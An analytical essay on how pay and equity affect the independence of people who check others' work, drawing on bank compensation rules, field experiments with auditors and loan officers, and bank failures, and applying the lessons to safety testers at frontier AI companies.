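If she had the same job and pay at a firm that earns 90 per cent of its profit from one product, blocking that product would cost her €27,000 of her bonus and €270,000 on her shares. The total, €297,000, is about two-thirds of her yearly pay and ninety times what the refusal cost her at the bank. She would more often ask for changes than block the product. But if her changes reduced the product's profit by only a tenth, she would lose €29,700, nine times what she lost by blocking an entire product at the bank.

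The table shows how much of this problem a firm can solve by separating her bonus from the product. In the top row, her whole bonus depends on the profit of the product she is checking. Principle 3 and Article 92 were meant to end this arrangement.

| What decides her bonus | Cost of blocking at the hundred-product bank | Cost of blocking at the one-product firm |
|---|---|---|
| The product's profit | €153,000 | €420,000 |
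| 80% compliance objectives, 20% whole-firm profit | €3,300 | €297,000 |
| Compliance objectives only | €3,000 | €270,000 |

Separating her bonus from the product removes about 98 per cent of the cost of saying no at the bank, but only 29 per cent at the one-product firm. Basing the bonus entirely on compliance objectives removes 36 per cent at the one-product firm, where nearly all of the remaining cost comes from her shares.

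Even these savings may be overstated. A firm that had just lost 90 per cent of its profit might cancel every bonus, and point (n) of Article 94 would give a bank good grounds to do so. She would then lose her full €150,000 bonus as well as €270,000 on her shares, for a total of €420,000, the same amount she would have lost if the firm had never separated her bonus from the product.

Shares also give her a reason to block a dangerous product, since they would be worthless if it bankrupted the firm. At the hundred-product bank, this incentive works well. Her shares are worth €297,000 if she blocks the product. If she approves it, they are worth €300,000, or nothing if it ruins the bank. Based only on the average value of her shares, she does better by blocking once the chance of ruin exceeds 1 per cent.

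At the one-product firm, blocking the product leaves her with shares worth only €30,000, so she does better by approving it unless the chance of ruin exceeds 90 per cent. Under these assumptions, the break-even chance always equals the product's share of the firm's value. The calculation leaves out harm to customers and the public. That harm lowers the value of her shares only if the firm has to pay for it or loses business.

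A frontier AI company that depends on one leading model is more like a one-product firm than a bank. Even if its safety testers had their own manager, their own objectives and a bonus that didn't depend on the model's sales, they would keep most of their financial interest in releasing it if they held a lot of the company's equity.

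## Did the rules change how banks pay and how well they are checked?

Nearly all the large economies adopted the pay rules, and most large banks seem to have stopped basing control staff's pay on the results of the units they check. There is much less evidence that the checking itself improved. Supervisors mostly looked at whether banks had changed their pay schemes. The best-known studies of risk managers measure how senior and well paid the managers are, not how well their pay is insulated from business results.

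### Adoption by governments

The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Compensation* (2010) came out six months after the detailed standards. The Board relied mostly on what national authorities told it, with some comments from banks and outside consultants. It already saw significant convergence on Principle 3, which covers control staff's pay. Some countries, including France and the UK, had written binding rules, while others, including Japan and the United States, relied mainly on guidance and supervisory reviews.

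The Financial Stability Board's *Implementing the FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and their Implementation Standards* (2013) reports that every member except Argentina and Indonesia had finished putting the principles into national rules or guidance by August 2013. But Brazil, China, India and Turkey had each left out at least one standard on linking pay to risk, either because they thought it didn't apply to them or because of domestic constraints such as labour law.

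By 2021, the Financial Stability Board thought banks had made enough progress that it no longer updated their status. In its *Effective Implementation of FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and Implementation Standards* (2021), 20 of 24 jurisdictions reported that they applied Principle 3 to large insurers through regulation or supervision. Brazil and Mexico had not addressed it, and Indonesia and Saudi Arabia marked it as not relevant. The authorities graded themselves, so their answers show which countries had a rule or supervisory policy, but not how strictly anyone enforced it.

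In the EU, the stricter pay rules applied to the employees a bank put on its list of identified staff. The European Banking Authority questioned 21 national supervisors in late 2011 for its *Survey on the implementation of the CEBS Guidelines on Remuneration Policies*. On average, banks in six countries had listed less than 1 per cent of their employees, while banks in two others had listed more than 10 per cent. Banks also disagreed about whether to list control staff. Human resources usually helped to draw up the list, the risk department did so less often, and compliance and audit had only a minor role.

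In 2014, when the EU introduced common criteria for identified staff, they made up 2.34 per cent of all staff on average, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the remuneration rules under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2016). Most member states had exempted some banks or employees from parts of the rules, in ways the Commission considered unlawful at the time. These exemptions mainly waived the requirements to defer bonuses and pay them in shares or similar instruments, so they probably did little to weaken the rule on independent pay for control staff.

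### What banks changed

In its 2010 review, the Financial Stability Board reported that banks had stopped tying control staff's pay to the results of individual business units. Any financial measures they still used covered the whole bank. The Board mentioned this in a short list of improvements and did not say how many banks had made the change.

For the Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011), US supervisors reviewed 25 large banking organisations, 16 of them American and nine the US operations of foreign banks. They started in late 2009 and pressed the firms to follow the new guidance during the review, so when they reported progress they were partly judging their own work.

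They were more satisfied with control staff's pay than with most other parts of the reform. The firms had "completed much of the necessary work in this area" and usually judged risk and control staff on how well they did their oversight duties, not on the results of the business they oversaw. Some firms had taken these staff out of the business units' bonus plans, and others had created separate bonus pools for them. But most firms still had work to do on adjusting other employees' bonuses for risk.

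The firms had not removed every link between risk officers' pay and profit. A risk officer's separate pool might still come out of a larger pool that grew with the whole firm's results. The Federal Reserve thought that in most cases this link was too weak to create a significant conflict of interest. That is consistent with how little pay a risk officer would lose by refusing one product at a bank that sells a hundred.

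At some firms, junior control staff who worked inside a business unit still received bonuses from that unit's pool. The Federal Reserve was willing to accept this if their work had nothing to do with decisions about taking risks or setting bonuses. That exception might cover someone who keeps a trading desk's records, but would be hard to defend for someone who checks whether the desk has exceeded its limits.

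The supervisors also noticed that business units could influence a checker's pay indirectly, because some firms asked colleagues from across the company to comment on each employee before setting bonuses. A trader who disliked a risk officer's decisions could lower her bonus by calling her uncooperative, even if the bonus had no formal connection to his profits. The Federal Reserve suggested clear policies, written records of any discretionary changes to bonuses, and reviews by internal audit.

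It named the 25 firms but did not specify which had done what, on the grounds that it relied on confidential information and that comparing firms at a single moment could mislead. It also gave no figures for control staff's pay. Some supervisors have such figures. By 2013, according to the Financial Stability Board, Saudi Arabia required banks to report the fixed and variable pay of control staff as a separate category.

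### The chief risk officer's bonus

The most recent of these reviews focuses on chief risk officers. In 2021, the Financial Stability Board asked its members about up to five large banks in each jurisdiction. The European Central Bank gave one answer for five euro-area countries, which the Board generally counted as five responses. The Board concluded that in most jurisdictions firms paid chief risk officers in line with Principle 3. Firms usually based these officers' bonuses on factors such as risk limits, audit results and regulatory compliance.

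Banks in almost all jurisdictions still used some measure of profit, such as return on equity, to assess the chief risk officer. Profit and similar financial measures typically made up less than half of the assessment, a smaller share than for the chief executive.

This may not be consistent with Principle 3. A chief risk officer oversees risk across the whole bank, so nearly all of its profit comes from areas she oversees. If return on equity determines 40 per cent of her €400,000 bonus, €160,000 depends on results that she may have to reduce by saying no. The Board did not discuss this problem.

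The Financial Stability Board was more worried that firms in some jurisdictions judged chief risk officers partly on costs, often on how much they had saved. A chief risk officer can meet such a target by leaving a vacancy open or replacing an expert with somebody cheaper. The Board warned that this could lead firms to invest too little in risk control. Such a bonus could satisfy a rule against paying a chief risk officer from the trading desk's profits and still reward her for weakening her own department.

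### Why compliance doesn't show better checking

None of the supervisors' reviews measured whether independently paid risk officers stopped more bad decisions. In 2013, the Financial Stability Board wrote that there was "still some way to go" before it could call the improvements in pay practices effective and sustainable. It had seen real changes in how banks paid people, but said their effect was hard to judge because the relationship between pay, governance and risk-taking varied between firms and over time.

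The European Commission had similar problems in 2016 and could not precisely measure how the pay rules had affected financial stability, partly because some of the rules were new and banks did not always apply them in full. The EU had also introduced many other reforms after the crisis, and the Commission found it very difficult to measure how incentives changed an individual's behaviour. Banks seldom used malus or clawback to cut bonuses, although the Commission thought the threat alone had some deterrent effect.

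The reviews contain some indirect evidence about control staff's influence. Before the crisis, risk managers at the large firms in the US review had little say in how bonuses were designed, and often did no more than report breaches of internal policy. By 2011, virtually all the firms involved them in designing pay, though at several their role was still informal or peripheral. The Federal Reserve observed that reform tended to move faster where risk managers were closely involved. But their involvement may not have been the cause, since firms that took risk seriously might have been more likely both to consult them and to reform quickly.

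The *Survey on the implementation of the CEBS Guidelines on Remuneration Policies* found that in many European countries, control staff were not guaranteed contact with the bodies that designed and approved pay policy, or access to the information they needed to take part. A compliance officer whose own bonus did not depend on business results could therefore still have no chance to object to a scheme that rewarded sales staff for misleading customers.

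### Studies of well-paid risk managers

Economists have come closer to measuring the quality of checking, but mostly with data from before the rules. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2009), in *Financial Regulation and Securitization*, studied US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders sold many of these loans to investors, so the lenders had less reason to check borrowers carefully.

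The four economists used a market rule of thumb that made a loan easier to sell if the borrower had a credit score of at least 620. Loans just above that line defaulted more often than loans just below it, even though a borrower with 621 points is hardly different from one with 619 and should, if anything, be slightly less likely to default. Keys and his colleagues inferred that lenders had been less careful with the loans they expected to sell.

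The study also measured each risk manager's power by their share of top executives' pay. Where that share was larger, the difference in defaults on either side of a credit score of 620 was smaller. This suggests that powerful risk managers made lenders check borrowers more carefully, but lenders did not set risk managers' pay at random. A cautious lender might both pay its risk manager well and choose better borrowers.

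Bubb and Kaufman (2014) criticized the method in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, arguing that lenders themselves used 620 as a cutoff for how closely to examine an application. They found jumps in defaults at that score even where loans did not become easier to sell. If they are right, the jump doesn't show that selling loans made lenders careless, and the smaller jump at lenders with well-paid risk managers is harder to interpret.

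In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of risk management at more than 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive and among its five best-paid people, or earned a lot relative to the chief executive. The index also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

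During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns, and less exposure to rare but very large losses. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with lower risk of such losses in the next. This makes it less likely that banks simply strengthened risk management after getting into trouble, but cautious boards could still have both appointed strong risk managers and avoided dangerous business.

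Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This result uses a different measure of standing and also supports the idea that standing matters. But the study covers the same crisis and has the same difficulty separating the risk officer's influence from the bank's general caution.

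All three studies are weak evidence for pay insulation. Two treat high pay as a sign of power, and neither distinguishes a large salary from a large package made up mostly of bonuses and shares. A chief risk officer who receives $3 million mainly in shares could raise a bank's score in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, while one on a fixed $500,000 might not. The studies better support the requirement to pay control staff enough for their role than the requirement to make their pay independent of results.

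### Failures after the rules

Official or commissioned reports on three later failures, at Wells Fargo, the US operations of Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, put more weight on control staff's authority, staffing and treatment by management than on their bonuses. The first two firms were among the 25 in the Federal Reserve's 2011 review, and Silicon Valley Bank was not. Bonuses may still have had an influence, since a risk officer who goes easy on a business unit for the sake of her pay is unlikely to write this down. The cases also don't show how often well-paid or well-insulated checkers prevented a failure.

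#### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo branch employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, because managers set aggressive sales targets and pressed staff hard to meet them. The bank eventually identified as many as 3.5 million accounts that employees might have opened without permission. It had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for related misconduct, so it knew about the problem well before the scandal became public in 2016.

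In their 2017 *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, Wells Fargo's independent directors blamed the sales culture and performance management of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The bank gave its divisions a lot of autonomy, and central control staff tended to defer to them. The Community Bank's own risk officer reported to the head of the division. Internal auditors examined the procedures for catching misconduct but did not try to find out why so many employees were committing it.

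The main faults were therefore in control staff's authority and management's response. Even if the risk officer's bonus had been separate from the division's sales, she would still have depended on the person whose business she was checking. A separate bonus wouldn't have made the auditors more curious either.

#### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one family's money, could not cover its losses. The bank had helped Archegos make huge bets on a few stocks, and had earned less than $20 million from the firm in 2020.

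A special committee of Credit Suisse's board commissioned the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the firm's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* appeared in July 2021. The investigators found that the bank's systems had detected the danger, but people in both the business and the risk department had failed to act on it. Archegos had far exceeded the bank's exposure limits. The bank wanted it to put up more money as security, but let it delay and kept doing business with it in the meantime. The investigators found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's employees.

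The investigators also criticised staffing. The bank had lost experienced risk managers, and some who remained were too junior or too stretched to challenge an important client's positions. A bonus target for cutting costs can encourage this sort of weakness, though the investigators did not attribute the failure to one. Risk staff had enough information to object and probably enough formal authority, but they did not press hard enough and senior managers did not make them.

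Credit Suisse dismissed nine people and imposed about $70 million in financial penalties, partly through malus and clawback. These tools worked as punishment, but employees had known for years that the bank could take such measures, and this had not been enough to make them reduce the exposure in time.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which fell in value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, examined both its own mistakes and the bank's in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

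The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. It had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk at times since 2017. When its model showed another breach in 2022, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the measured risk without changing the actual risk. A model validator with enough standing might have stopped them, but only if managers had been willing to accept an inconvenient result.

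The bank's pay practices were also at fault, though the Federal Reserve's criticism concerned senior managers. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and, through 2022, was not tied to any measure of risk. Twelve years after US regulators issued their guidance on incentive pay, these managers still had a financial reason to put short-term profit ahead of sound risk management.

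## Does pay alter the judgement of people who check others' work?

Pay can alter a checker's judgement, and the best evidence comes from outside banks' risk departments. After researchers in India changed how pollution auditors got work and were paid, the auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit. Bank loan officers have approved more loans, and rated them as safer, when they earned more for approvals. The research shows the harm of paying for approvals more clearly than the benefit of a flat salary, and little of it covers pay in shares.

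Experiments are especially useful here because researchers can assign pay at random, unlike the lenders in the studies of risk managers' relative pay.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most convincing experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

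Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But a plant that disliked its report could hire another firm next time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that audit prices were suspiciously low. Plants in the study that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

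#### What the researchers changed

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditor from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew this percentage, but not which readings the staff would repeat.

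In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with those of the colleges and paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half, 40,000 to the next 25% and 35,000 to the least accurate 25%. The average stayed at 45,000.

The flat fee insulated the auditor's pay, since she earned the same amount whatever she reported. Random assignment dealt with a separate problem, the client's power to replace her. The colleges' visits and the accuracy bonus went beyond insulation by giving her a reason to get the answer right.

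#### What happened to the reports

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The law limited dust and soot in chimney gas to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit, and that 73 per cent were at 75 to 100 per cent of it. The colleges found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded the limit and only 19 per cent were in that range.

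The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please her client would have no reason to make a clean plant look worse. Many auditors probably skipped the measurement and wrote down a number just under the limit because this was cheaper, so the old system had led to careless work as well as bias.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end the problem. For dust and soot, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings were still in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

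In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each firm with itself and test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, reported readings differed by roughly 27 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

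This comparison uses only the auditors' reports. The researchers also compared each firm's readings with the colleges' readings at the same plants. They had far less data for this, and the difference within firms was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings normally vary. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

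The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. The Board warned of closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 per cent. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest audit. If the Board had never punished anyone, the auditors could have become just as honest and pollution might not have fallen.

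The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

They also roughly estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive".

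#### Why the trial can't isolate pay

All the plants in the new system got the same package, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the flat fee. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. Under a flat fee, auditors known to be lenient would still win business if plants chose their own auditors. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers, or accept a private payment from the plant.

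Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that auditors who already had a flat fee, no client to please and a real risk of a repeat visit became more accurate when they were also paid for accuracy. However, the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed at the turn of the year could have caused the jump.

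The repeat visits may also have improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at a plant under the old system, where they did not expect it, reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

The higher fee probably did little by itself, because a firm that worked under both systems had the extra money in either case but was more honest only under the new one. The fee may still have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the Board struck them off. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Similarly, the adequate pay that most banking rules require for control staff may not make them more careful if nobody ever reviews their work.

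A bank's risk officer is also in a different position from a Gujarat auditor, because she does not depend on the trader whose positions she checks to rehire her every year. A bank that invented its risk figures would probably be found out eventually. False reporting was widespread in Gujarat before the reform, so a similar change at a reasonably well-run bank would probably have a smaller effect.

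### Indian loan officers on different bonuses

A second experiment is closer to an employee's ordinary work. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited loan officers from several Indian commercial banks and had them judge real applications for small business loans. The typical participant was 35 and had ten years' experience. Other staff had collected the applications, and the officers approved or declined each one from its file without meeting the customer, much as a checker would.

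A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which customers had repaid. In each session, an officer judged six files: four from customers who had repaid, one from a customer who had defaulted, and one from an applicant the lender had turned down. The researchers did not tell the officers this ratio.

#### The pay schemes

The researchers assigned the bonus schemes at random, and the same officer could work under different schemes in different sessions. They compared three main types.

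Under weak accuracy pay, the officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the customer had repaid, nothing for approving one that had defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. If she cared only about the money, she would approve a loan whenever she thought the chance of repayment was above 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, for example, approving would earn her 12 rupees on average, compared with 10 for declining.

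Strong accuracy pay gave the loan officer a larger reward for approving a good loan and a penalty for approving a bad one. Under volume pay, she earned the same amount for every loan she approved, whether or not the customer had repaid, so an officer who cared only about money would approve all six applications without reading them.

The sums were small but not trivial to the participants, since an average session paid about one and a half times the typical participant's hourly wage.

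#### Effort and approvals

The researchers measured effort by counting how many sections of each file officers opened. In some sessions, they also gave officers an allowance and charged them 3 rupees from it for each section beyond the basic ones, letting them keep the rest. Officers on strong accuracy pay opened about 0.4 more sections than those on weak accuracy pay when reading was free, and 0.8 to 1.2 more when they were charged. Volume pay did not clearly reduce effort, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful reduction.

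Under weak accuracy pay, the officers approved 71 per cent of applications. Volume pay raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points, and many of the extra approvals were loans that had gone bad. Strong accuracy pay reduced total approvals only slightly, but made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted. It also raised the lender's profit by about $150 to $175 per approved loan, or roughly 3 per cent of a typical loan.

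Volume pay therefore made the officers' judgement worse, but they still declined about a fifth of the applications, and gave up money each time. Cole and colleagues suggest that they did so because they were thinking of their careers and reputations. Officers also differed in how much they read under any scheme. One at the 75th percentile for effort opened about 45 per cent more sections than one at the 25th. Choosing conscientious people might therefore matter as much as choosing the right bonus, although personality had little effect on how an officer responded to a bonus.

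#### Risk ratings that nobody paid for

The officers also scored each applicant's credit risk from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that the score did not affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment would never review it. An officer on volume pay could have approved a doubtful loan and still scored the applicant's risk honestly without losing any pay.

Officers on volume pay still scored the same applications as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations according to the paper's detailed results and up to 0.3 according to its introduction. Anyone who later compared the loans by their internal scores might therefore have underestimated the risk the bank was taking.

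Cole and colleagues offer three possible explanations but cannot choose between them. The officers may have read less carefully and missed warning signs. They may have feared looking foolish if they approved a loan they had scored badly. Or they may have convinced themselves that the loans were sound. The third explanation is the most worrying for a bank that relies on its checkers' written assessments, because an officer who believes her own score cannot correct it when asked to be honest.

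#### Waiting for the bonus

In some sessions the researchers paid the bonus three months late, which weakened its effect considerably. In the sessions where reading cost money, officers on strong accuracy pay bought about 1.2 more sections than those on weak accuracy pay when both groups got their money at once. When officers on strong accuracy pay had to wait, they bought about 0.5 fewer. The paper's introduction describes a milder effect, with effort falling by 5 to 14 per cent, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

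Delaying pay also reduced the harm from paying loan officers by volume. Officers whose pay was delayed approved about as many loans as those paid immediately, but their loans were more profitable.

The experiment tested only the effect of waiting for pay, so it doesn't establish that deferral makes banks' control staff less careful. The researchers already knew which loans had failed and learned nothing more during the three months, whereas a bank can use the delay to see how a product that its risk officer approved turns out. The experiment does suggest that a reward for good checking is less effective if it arrives late, so a bank might prefer to pay part of it soon after a careful review of the officer's work.

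The researchers also tested a simple clawback. They gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, enough to cover the worst possible result, and took money back for bad approvals. These officers seemed to read a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the loans they approved were only slightly more profitable, if at all. Officers may respond differently to the threat of losing a year's bonus than to a penalty of a few dollars.

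### A bank that stopped paying a flat salary

Cole and colleagues did not compare their incentive schemes with a flat salary. A US bank made that comparison possible when it moved some of its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how many loans they made. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) reports that these officers made 31 per cent more new loans, that the loans were 15 per cent larger, and that the default rate rose by 24 per cent. Together, the increases in the number of loans and the default rate imply that about 62 per cent more loans defaulted.

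The approved loans looked no riskier on paper. Officers on volume pay gave more weight to facts that fit into a form, such as a credit score, and the bank's statistical model of defaults stopped being useful. An experienced loan officer notices what the form leaves out, such as an applicant's inability to explain his own accounts. The officers on volume pay may have stopped looking for such signs, or stopped acting on them.

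*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that officers on volume pay gained more influence over which loans the bank approved, although their recommendations had not become more informative. Loans made at the end of the month were also more likely to go bad, perhaps because officers were trying to raise their monthly totals.

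The main difficulty is that the rise in defaults could come partly from a different set of applicants, not only from laxer judgement. The bank wanted its loan officers to look for new customers, and they did. People who borrow because an officer approached them may be more likely to default than people who walk in, for reasons that application forms don't record. The finding also applies more directly to people who both sell and check than to people who only check.

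#### Can a bank replace judgement with a cut-off?

If pay distorts a loan officer's judgement, a bank could approve every loan whose score passes a fixed mark instead of relying on that judgement, but the officer may still be able to change the information behind the score. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines such a system, in which officers still earned more for making more loans. When an application fell short, they entered it again with different information until it passed.

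This looked deliberate because the number of attempts changed sharply around the cut-off, and the officers adjusted when the bank moved it. Loans that had needed more attempts were also more likely to default, which is hard to explain if the officers were only correcting typing errors.

A fixed threshold therefore moves discretion to an earlier stage, when someone chooses what to enter and when to stop trying. Someone who tests an AI model against a fixed threshold has similar choices. A record of every attempt, including failures, would at least show a reviewer how often the checker had tried.

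### Checkers whose employer has a stake

In all of these studies, the checkers' earnings depended on particular clients or decisions. There is less evidence about checkers who gain when the whole firm does well, as employees with shares do.

Credit rating agencies offer a partial comparison. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and many earn their fees from the borrowers they rate. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

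Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one rating agency, both of which assessed complex securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that worked closer to the business, and the gap predicted later downgrades. The agency's overall interest was the same for both teams, which suggests that distance from the client can help even if the employer still has a stake. But the teams may also have differed in skill or information, and the study did not measure how individual analysts were paid.

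#### Company lawyers with equity

The closest evidence on equity pay is about general counsel, the most senior lawyers in their companies. They are supposed to stop colleagues from breaking the law, but many are also executives who help plan deals and strategy. *Executive Gatekeepers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2015) examines whether these lawyers' pay affects how they divide their effort between the two jobs.

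They measured how strongly a lawyer's wealth depended on the share price using delta, the amount an executive gains when the shares rise by 1 per cent. A general counsel with $2 million of shares, for example, has a delta of $20,000. According to the draft, an increase of one standard deviation in delta reduces the lawyers' effect in preventing securities fraud by at least two-thirds. The paper's 2016 version gives a much smaller loss, about a quarter of breaches. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on either.

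Companies also choose which lawyers get a lot of equity. A board that wants a dealmaker may hire a different sort of lawyer, offer more shares and tolerate more legal risk. Morse and colleagues tried to address this with sociologists' work on professionals with divided loyalties, but that is less convincing than assigning pay at random would be.

Even if the result is right, it may not show biased judgement. A general counsel with a large shareholding might spend her time on an acquisition instead of compliance. Shares could not distract a risk officer or auditor in this way if she only checks others' work. They could still make her slower to believe bad news about the company, but the study doesn't separate this effect from distraction.

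### Bias, distrust and lost effort

Separating three problems makes the findings easier to apply: biased judgement, distrust among readers of a checker's reports, and loss of effort when nothing depends on the quality of the checker's work. The table lists what each of the main studies of pay found about bias.

| Study | What changed or differed | Evidence of bias | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
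| Duflo and colleagues | Client chooses and pays the auditor, or a package with flat pay and repeat visits | Strong: about 80% fewer false passes | Pay was only one part of the package |
| Cole and colleagues | Pay for accuracy or for volume | Strong: more approvals and higher ratings of the same files | Small sums in an artificial setting |
| Agarwal and Ben-David | Fixed salary or pay for volume | Moderate: higher default rate | Officers also found new customers |
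| Morse and colleagues | More or less equity | Weak: less fraud prevented | Companies chose the lawyers and their pay |

Distrust can do damage even if a particular checker is honest. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the Pollution Control Board thought the audits so unreliable that it hardly used them, and reviewed most reports only as a formality. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, partly on the grounds that the Board did not follow them up. The Board would have ignored even an accurate report, because it could not tell it from one that a plant had bought. Independent pay can therefore be useful even if it doesn't change how a checker works, provided that the people who read the checker's reports know about it.

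The main argument against paying checkers only a flat salary is that they put in less effort, because reading more of a file earns them nothing extra. The Indian loan officers read more when a correct decision earned them more, and the Gujarat auditors seem to have become more accurate when the researchers added a bonus to their flat fee. A bank can insulate checkers' pay from business results and still offer a bonus for accuracy, since that bonus does not depend on whether their conclusions favour the business.

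Paying checkers for accuracy requires someone to find out the right answer fairly soon. In Gujarat, the colleges could repeat a measurement within days. More than 90 per cent of defaults on the Indian loans came within five months. A bank may need years to learn whether a product was safe, and may never find out if its risk officer blocked the product. It could instead have a second expert repeat a sample of the officer's reviews without seeing her conclusions.

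## How are safety testers at frontier AI companies paid, and what would a warning cost them?

Safety testers at frontier AI companies usually receive a salary and company equity, apparently on the same terms as their colleagues. Suppose a tester owns $5 million of shares, and blocking a release would cut the share price by 10 per cent. A warning that raises the chance of a block by 50 percentage points would then cost her $250,000 on average. She would lose less, or gain, if the warning also saved the company from an expensive disaster. No publicly documented case shows that a tester's equity changed a test result.

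### Salary and equity

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called equity "a major component of the total compensation" in a May 2024 listing for an administrative job that involved managing calendars and expense claims. The salary was $140,000 to $190,000, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Since Anthropic offered equity for this job, it very probably offered it to the people testing its models as well, but the listing doesn't show how much they got.

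Much of this equity is options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price. That price averaged $1.30 for the options Anthropic granted in 2024. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December 2026. At that share price, an employee with about 41,000 of those options had a gain of roughly $5 million before tax.

Holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, about $73 billion of it vested. The total comes to more than $22 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. That average is misleading because founders and former employees own some of the options, and early recruits got theirs at much lower prices than recent ones.

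Two outside firms estimated how Anthropic's employees share this wealth. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million of equity. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million each of vested equity. Both firms relied on models, and Reuters could not verify either estimate. Neither firm estimated testers' holdings separately, so a tester with $5 million is plausible but not necessarily typical.

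Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest. At the end of June, the company still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for these units, over an average of about 2.1 years, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. This suggests that employees have a lot of equity still to earn, though the figure is an accounting expense and not the amount they will receive. A tester who resigns or loses her job after a dispute about a release would normally forfeit any unvested units.

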